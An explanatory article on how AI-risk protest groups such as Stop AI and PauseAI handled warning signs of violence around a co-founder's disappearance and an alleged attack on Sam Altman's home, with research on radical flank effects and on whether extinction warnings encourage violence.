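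Kirchner's friends had noticed that he was under strain. He often talked about how AI might kill his sister, and a fellow activist had sometimes urged him to tone things down. On a podcast in October 2024, he said that criminal records didn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". But many peaceful activists are frightened and willing to be arrested, so none of this showed that he would hurt anyone.

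The week in November was different because his behaviour had changed. A man known for his commitment to nonviolence had reportedly rejected it, had allegedly hit a colleague and wanted money he wouldn't account for. Each might have had an innocent explanation, but together they warranted action that day. A group is more likely to connect such signs if members report them all to the same two people, who write down what happened and when.

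In Moreno-Gama's case, the signs were scattered across PauseAI's server, Stop AI's forum and the podcast exchange, and the people in each place probably didn't know about the other two. PauseAI and Stop AI had not worked together since their split, but they could still share warnings about violence. They would need to limit these warnings to explicit talk of harming people, or they would soon be sharing gossip about difficult volunteers.

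Stop AI gave the right answer to his question about violence, but the answer ended the conversation. A moderator could have sent him a private message asking why he wanted to know. He might have ignored it or lied, and a kind message can't treat psychosis, if he had it. But sending one would have taken five minutes, and a worrying reply would have given Stop AI something definite to report.

### Expulsion and the police

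Stop AI had good reason to expel Kirchner. If Hall's account is true, keeping him would have put other members in danger and shown everyone that the rule against violence didn't apply to founders. Expulsion took away his access to the group's money, meetings and name.

Expelling Kirchner couldn't take away his anger, or any plans he may have had. An expelled member also loses the people most likely to notice that something is wrong, and perhaps the work that gave them hope. Kirchner announced online just before 4 a.m. on the Friday that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and he was gone that morning. Nobody can say whether losing his place in the group contributed to his disappearance. Before expelling someone, a group can decide who will keep in touch with them, whether a relative or doctor could help, and whom to warn.

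Stop AI did some of this. Members met Kirchner after the alleged assault and kept talking to him, and Hall spent two and a half weeks looking for him in the hills and alleys of the Bay Area, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. The group's public statement told him "We care about you" and ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader found this really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear the group's co-founder. The statement addressed a missing friend, the group's supporters and frightened OpenAI employees together, but the employees needed a separate message with only the facts.

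A group should tell the police about violence that has already happened and about any threat against particular people, even if members aren't sure the person means it, because the group doesn't have the powers or the training to find out. Stop AI's members did this on the Monday but didn't contact the companies until Friday. In hindsight they waited too long, though on Monday Kirchner was apologizing and members knew where he was.

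Calling the police is harder for activists who are facing charges. Several Stop AI members were facing trial for blocking doors, and they might reasonably fear that officers would also ask about the next blockade. It would help to agree in advance on a written rule that members report danger to people but have no duty to inform on peaceful protests. Members then wouldn't have to decide during a crisis whether calling the police would betray a friend.

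### Peaceful disruption

Blocking a door breaks the law and annoys people, but it isn't an attack on anyone. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). PauseAI would forbid both this occupation and the door-locking for which Wynd Kaufmyn was jailed the same month, and it counts even property damage as violence. Stop AI draws on an older tradition of civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law openly and accept the punishment.

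A group that treated every arrest at such protests as a warning sign of violence would spend its time watching the wrong people. People who warn about radicalization sometimes see these protests as a step towards violence, and Kirchner's history seems to fit, since he was on trial for blocking OpenAI's doors when he disappeared. But none of his three co-defendants, including Kaufmyn, is known to have attacked anyone.

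### What a radical flank does to moderates

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's more extreme groups do to its moderate ones. A radical group might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might make the whole cause look dangerous.

In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was the same for everyone, and another group in the same movement, which varied in how radical it was. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. They also saw the moderates as less radical by contrast and identified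 with them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

The result was statistically clear but not necessarily large. An experiment with about 1,400 people split into two equal groups can reliably detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a small change around a real protest. They surveyed the same British people before and after a week of motorway blockades by Just Stop Oil in November 2022, and support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Other events that week might have contributed, and the protests were disruptive but peaceful.

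Political scientist Erica Chenoweth and sociologist Kurt Schock studied much more serious violence in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015). They examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Campaigns with an armed movement alongside them were no more likely to succeed. Some did succeed, but seldom because of the armed movement. Armed struggle tended to hurt campaigns indirectly by reducing the number of ordinary people who took part.

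The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. Readers may feel warmer towards a moderate group after hearing about a violent one, and people may still stay away from a march where they expect trouble. Neither study closely matches the AI cases. The armed flanks in one study were organized forces fighting governments, whereas the attack on Altman's home was allegedly carried out by one man. The experiments in the other study told people plainly that the moderate and violent groups were separate.

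Contrast with radicals can help a moderate group only if the public can tell the two apart. In a 2018 experiment, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that when protesters themselves used violence, people thought them less reasonable and supported them less. Reports about Moreno-Gama mentioned PauseAI's server, and some commentators called him one of its activists, so the attack is more likely to have hurt PauseAI than helped it. Nobody seems to have published a poll that would settle this, but even evidence that the attack helped PauseAI would be no reason to welcome it, because it could have killed someone.

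The cases also did practical damage to Stop AI. Its defence team had served Altman with a subpoena in November 2025, and the group hoped he would be questioned in court about extinction. Members told SFGATE that the subpoena lapsed because Kirchner missed the hearing where the court was to discuss it. After the firebombing, a Stop AI leader told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

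### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

After the attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as quoted in FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*.

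The fullest case for a link is the Techdirt article that the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote after Kirchner's disappearance. She argues that people who believe the world is about to end can come to see almost any action as a small sacrifice, and that young, anxious followers are the most vulnerable. In her view, the groups create the conditions for violence by repeating that everyone will soon die, though she doesn't claim that they ask for it.

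The groups reply that they forbid violence and give frightened people something lawful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI and its funder, the Future of Life Institute, condemned the attack. *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) calls it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of these groups. He warns that ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment.

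Two cases can't show which side is right. Very many people have heard that AI might cause human extinction, and almost none have attacked anyone, so the warning isn't enough by itself to make someone violent. But it could influence a rare person who is already unwell or desperate. Nobody knows whether Moreno-Gama would have attacked some other target if he had never heard of AI risk. The warning might also be true, in which case keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

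In survey experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe gave people political messages with or without mild metaphors of fighting. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. Kalmoe measured attitudes rather than violent behavior, but the finding gives PauseAI US some reason to keep figurative threats off its signs.

Early on, Stop AI accused OpenAI in literal terms of the "attempted murder of everyone". Techdirt quotes a September 2024 post in which co-founder Guido Reichstadter wrote that many AI developers would be shot if society took precautions in proportion to the danger. That post is hard to reconcile with the group's later claim that it had always been nonviolent. People who hear that a technology may kill people can still look to laws and treaties, but if they hear that named people are murdering their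 families, they may start thinking about self-defence. The insults that divided PauseAI and PauseAI US are a different problem, since calling someone a sellout doesn't suggest that anyone needs to stop them by force.

Critics sometimes argue that campaigners who really expected extinction would turn to violence, so their restraint shows they don't believe it. *You can't trust violence* answers that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Terrorism would also push governments to treat AI as a national security issue, making public oversight and international agreements harder to get. Campaigners who want a treaty therefore have practical reasons to oppose violence, however high they think the risk is.

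But a group shouldn't rely only on that argument. According to Hall, Kirchner said nonviolence wasn't working, and someone who believes that may decide the argument no longer applies. A rule against hurting people has to hold even when the campaign is losing. After Kirchner left, Hall said that Stop AI would talk more about the future it hoped for, "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary".
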